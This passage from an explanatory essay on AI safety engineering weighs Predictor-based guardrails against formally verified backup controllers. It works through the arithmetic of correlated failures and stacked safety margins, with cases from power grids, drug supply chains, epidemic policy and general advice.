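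For probabilities, then, asking more models adds little. It could help more with listing hazards, because the models don't have to agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, though partly by luck, since the questions were multiple-choice. Someone with a legal question still has to work out which model to believe, but engineers can list every plausible hazard that any model names and require the controller to cope with them all. They would miss only the hazards that no model names, although a longer list makes the controller more expensive.

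None of these studies measured how often models overlook the same hazard in a physical system, and none tested scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues expect a Predictor could use the same data and network designs as a language model. If so, a hazard that nobody has written about would be hard for either to find.

### What a verified controller gives a guardrail

Engineers can reduce the risk that two safety systems fail because of the same error by making one of them very simple. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

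Littlewood and Rushby show that a complex system and a simple one fail together with a probability of at most pA × pB, where pA is the probability that the complex system fails in a given emergency and pB is the probability that the simple system has any fault. If the simple system has no fault, it works every time, leaving aside worn-out parts. If it has a fault, at worst it fails whenever the complex system does. If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 1%, the bound is 10⁻⁵. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues stress in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that this argument works only if one system is simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

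If the two approaches were combined, the guardrail with its Predictor would be the complex system, and the verified backup controller would be the simple one. The 1% would have to include the chance that the backup's world model is wrong, since a proof based on an inaccurate model of the grid doesn't guarantee that the controller will prevent a blackout.

Doubts about the two systems can also be correlated if the same people or the same AI built both. Suppose the builders are equally likely to have done well, with pA at 10⁻⁴ and pB at 0.1%, or badly, with pA at 1.9 × 10⁻³ and pB at 1.9%. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 1%, but the average of the products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the earlier bound.

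A verified backup also supplies the cautious default that Bengio and colleagues require when a guardrail blocks an action, and it can limit the damage from a Predictor's mistakes. Suppose a Predictor advises on 1,000 battery trades a day and is wrong on ten of them. Each of those ten might leave the grid short of power without a verified controller. The controller stops them from pushing the frequency below its limit, as long as the model used to verify it is accurate, but they can still lose money.

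Limits like this might also bring more harms under the 2026 safety theorem, which covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. Suppose the health ministry's software can approve closing mobile vaccination teams in only one district a month, and requires a new estimate each time. Closing the teams in all 50 districts would then take 50 wrong estimates over more than four years. One mistaken belief could still cause all 50, but officials would have time to notice that children were dying. Proving that the software enforces the limit is a small, bounded task, but getting officials to obey the software is a larger and more open-ended one.

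### How mistakes and margins add up

If the Predictor's estimates become premises of a proof, their errors carry over into the result. Suppose the grid certificate assumes that the generators store at least 30 gigajoules and that the batteries can supply at least 500 megawatts, and the Predictor assigns each assumption a probability of 99%. From these premises, the verifier may prove a risk of 10⁻⁹, but the probability that at least one premise is false could be as high as 2%. If the Predictor is overconfident and should have assigned each only 90%, that probability could be 20%, even though the proof would be just as valid.

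Shared errors do less harm to a proof than separate ones, because a proof needs all its premises to be true. If two estimates are each wrong 1% of the time, the proof is at risk 1% of the time when they always go wrong together, and 2% when they go wrong on separate occasions. Shared errors do more harm to a pair of guards, because the grid is protected as long as either guard works. Engineers can therefore reasonably use one Predictor for several premises of a proof, but they shouldn't rely on it for two guards that are meant to back each other up.

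Caution can also compound until the system allows nothing. Suppose the best estimate of the largest loss on a grid is 400 megawatts, and the batteries can supply 600. The Predictor adds 25% in case it is wrong, the engineer adds another 25%, the verifier's approximations add 20%, and the regulator requires 20% on top. The requirement is now 400 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 900 megawatts, which the batteries can't supply, so the verifier rejects every plan. In the exploding-bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a single very cautious setting blocked almost every action.

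Each of the four margins is reasonable by itself. But if the uncertainties behind them are independent, they are unlikely to go wrong in the same direction at once. The usual way to combine independent uncertainties is to add their squares and take the square root:

√(0.25² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.45

A single margin of 45% gives a requirement of about 580 megawatts, which the batteries can meet. The formula gives too small a margin if the uncertainties have a common cause, for example if the engineer took her figure from a similar AI model. Even then, it would be better for everyone to pass on a best estimate with its uncertainty, and for one person to add one margin at the end.

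A proof can also make people trust its assumptions more than they should. ARIA expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and it is funding tools to help people audit them. But a busy operator might audit less. Suppose control-room staff catch half of all model failures in time, which keeps the second term at 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the operator sees the figure of 10⁻⁹ and dismisses the staff, the risk doubles to 10⁻³ even though the proof is correct. Publishing both terms of the inequality side by side would make that mistake less likely.

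### Four cases, from a grid to general advice

Whether the combination reduces risk depends on how much a verifier can prove and whether a fallback exists:

| Case | What a verifier can prove | What someone has to estimate | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | The frequency stays within its limits for every listed loss | Stored energy, battery wear, the chance of an unlisted failure | Yes: a backup controller, then relays |
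| Drug supply chain | Stocks last while demand and delivery times stay within limits | Demand, delays, factory closures | For a few weeks: reserve stocks |
| Epidemic policy | The model's parts fit together and the software computes it correctly | How the disease spreads and how people respond | Doubtful: waiting can cost lives |
| General advice to the public | The software blocks listed content and gets its sums right | Nearly everything else, including what the person will do | Often: decline to answer or refer the person to an expert |

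On the grid, the two approaches should mostly cancel each other's errors. Measurements correct the estimated quantities, and a Predictor that can only add hazards makes the proof more conservative. In the seconds after a failure, the verified backup acts without the Predictor.

The drug supply chain, which ARIA's SAILS team is studying, is a more mixed case. Suppose a hospital uses about 100 doses of a drug a day and reorders when it has 3,000 left. If demand never exceeds 150 doses a day and deliveries never take more than 20 days, the hospital can't run out, because it needs at most 20 × 150 = 3,000 doses while it waits. Suppose a Predictor estimates a 3% chance that demand or delivery time will exceed its limit within a year. The hospital's risk of running out that year is then at most 3%, and a better proof can't reduce that figure.

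The hospital could reorder at 6,000 doses to allow for 40-day delays, but storage costs money and drugs expire. Early warning of a factory closure might help more, because it would give the hospital time to find another supplier. But if every hospital uses the same Predictor, they will all place extra orders on the same day, and deliveries could take longer than the proof assumes. The reserve stock, which is the fallback, lasts only 20 to 30 days.

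In an epidemic, a correct warning may not help much, because there may be nothing safe to fall back on. If cases double every week, a ministry that waits two weeks for better data will have four times as many. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being seriously wrong, a Predictor catches 90% of such failures, and the fallback fails half the time. The second term is then 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 16.5%. Even a perfect Predictor would only reduce it to 15%, because the fallback would still fail half the time.

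An AI adviser that takes general questions can usually decline to answer any one of them, although declining is dangerous when someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding. The difficulty is the number of answers it gives. If it answers 10 million questions a day and one answer in a million causes serious harm, it seriously harms ten people a day. Having a second AI model check the answers would help less than it seems if the two models share errors, as forecasting models do. A verifier can still be useful for the software around the adviser, for instance by proving that this software never sends someone's medical records anywhere without permission.

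### Checking for consistency instead of correctness

ARIA suggests that it may be necessary to shift "the verification target from correctness to consistency" for scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and economics, where the causes are uncertain and the evidence is of many kinds. It gives the idea only one sentence and no example. A reasonable reading is that a verifier would check whether the parts of a model fit together and agree with the data and established facts, without claiming that the model is true.

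Suppose that in an epidemic, each infected person infects 1.5 others on average. Two models agree on that figure but divide it differently between schools and everywhere else:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per person in schools | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Infections per person elsewhere | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total with schools open | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total with schools closed | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| New cases after five rounds of infection with schools closed, starting from 1,000 | About 170 | About 3,700 |

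Both models reproduce the past case numbers and are internally consistent, so a verifier would pass both. But closing the schools ends the epidemic in model A and only slows it in model B.

The check is still worth making. It would reject a third model with 1.1 infections per person in schools and 0.7 elsewhere, because these add up to 1.8. A ministry could also look for a policy that works in every model that passes. Closing the schools and halving infections everywhere else brings the total down to 0.35 in model A and 0.65 in model B, so the epidemic shrinks in both. A verifier could prove this for the two models together, much as it proves that a controller can handle every loss on a list. If model A is right, however, the restrictions outside schools would be unnecessary.

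A Predictor could assign each model a probability, but to give model A 60%, it would need evidence beyond the total case numbers, which fit both models equally well. It could also suggest a test, such as closing the schools in one region. For every 1,000 cases there, the next round would bring about 700 under model A and 1,300 under model B. But if the same Predictor wrote both models, it may have left the true explanation out of both, and checking them for consistency wouldn't reveal the omission.

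For general advice, a consistency check could test whether an adviser gives the same answer when someone rephrases a question, and whether its answers contradict one another. An adviser that consistently repeats a common medical myth could pass. Even advisers with all their facts right can disagree. Suppose an 85-year-old woman can expect to live three more years without an operation. With it, she has a 10% chance of dying in surgery and can otherwise expect five years, which is 4.5 years on average. One adviser puts the length of her life first and recommends the operation. Another puts living to see her granddaughter's wedding next month first and advises her to wait. A verifier could confirm that both reason correctly from the same figures, but the choice between them depends on what she wants.
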